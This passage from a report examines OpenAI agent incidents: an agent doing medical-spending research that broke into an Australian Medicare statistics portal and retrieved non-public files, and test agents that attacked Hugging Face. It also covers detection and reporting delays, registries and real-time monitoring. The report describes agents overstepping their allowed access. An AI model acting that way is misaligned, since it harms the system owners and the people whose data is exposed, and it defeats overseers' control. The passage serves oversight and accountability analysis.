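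OpenAI says it later ran the automatic review system from its products on records of the incident, and that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company ran this test itself, already knowing what had happened, but the test does address the question that the on-call staff got wrong in June.

### The June intrusion into a Medicare portal

The other incident involved one agent, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending. It happened on 19 June, Australian time, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved data, including some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients'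 records.

OpenAI's security team found the intrusion in a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs and had documented it by 12 August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public tip-off address at the agency that runs the portal, where nobody noticed the message until the following afternoon.

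The intrusion therefore went undetected for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then took at least 29 more days to tell the agency. A registry entry saying that the agent was researching medical spending would have been accurate on the day of the break-in and would have looked harmless. The table separates what OpenAI knew about the agents' existence from what it knew about their behaviour.

| Date | Event | Did OpenAI know the agents were running? | Did it know what they were doing? |
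|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent enters the Medicare portal | Yes, as one of a vast number of runs | No |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the security test | Yes | In part |
| 11–13 July | Agents from the test attack Hugging Face | Yes | No |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | Yes | Yes, in outline |
| 23–29 July | A version of the model remains in use after the reported shutdown | Not all of them | Yes, in outline |
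| By 12 August | A review finds the Medicare intrusion | It was reviewing past runs | Yes |

A registry might have made the review faster. If each run's entry had recorded whether the agent could reach the internet, the security team could have started with the runs that had access. It could also have checked the registry to see whether it had a transcript for every agent, since a review of transcripts can't find an agent that left none. Searches at other companies have the same limit. Dave Orr of Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that his company had searched hundreds of millions of records for similar intrusions and found nothing, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*, a Polish report that cites the BBC. That result is reassuring only about the agents whose records Anthropic kept.

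OpenAI responded by watching agents more closely. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the same inquiry in October that it now monitors tests in real time, with an alarm for improper use of the internet. He said this let OpenAI notify the state government of New South Wales of a later intrusion within 48 hours. That is one case, and Kwon had an incentive to present it favourably, but 48 hours is a large improvement on 83 days.

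When OpenAI documented the intrusion, it already knew whose portal its agent had entered, so neither a registry nor an alarm would have shortened the 29 days that followed. Kwon said OpenAI would support a legal duty to report breaches. The Australian government plans to introduce one in its AI legislation next year, according to the Czech Computertrends report *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Companies would have to immediately report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by their models, and a new regulator could penalise them.
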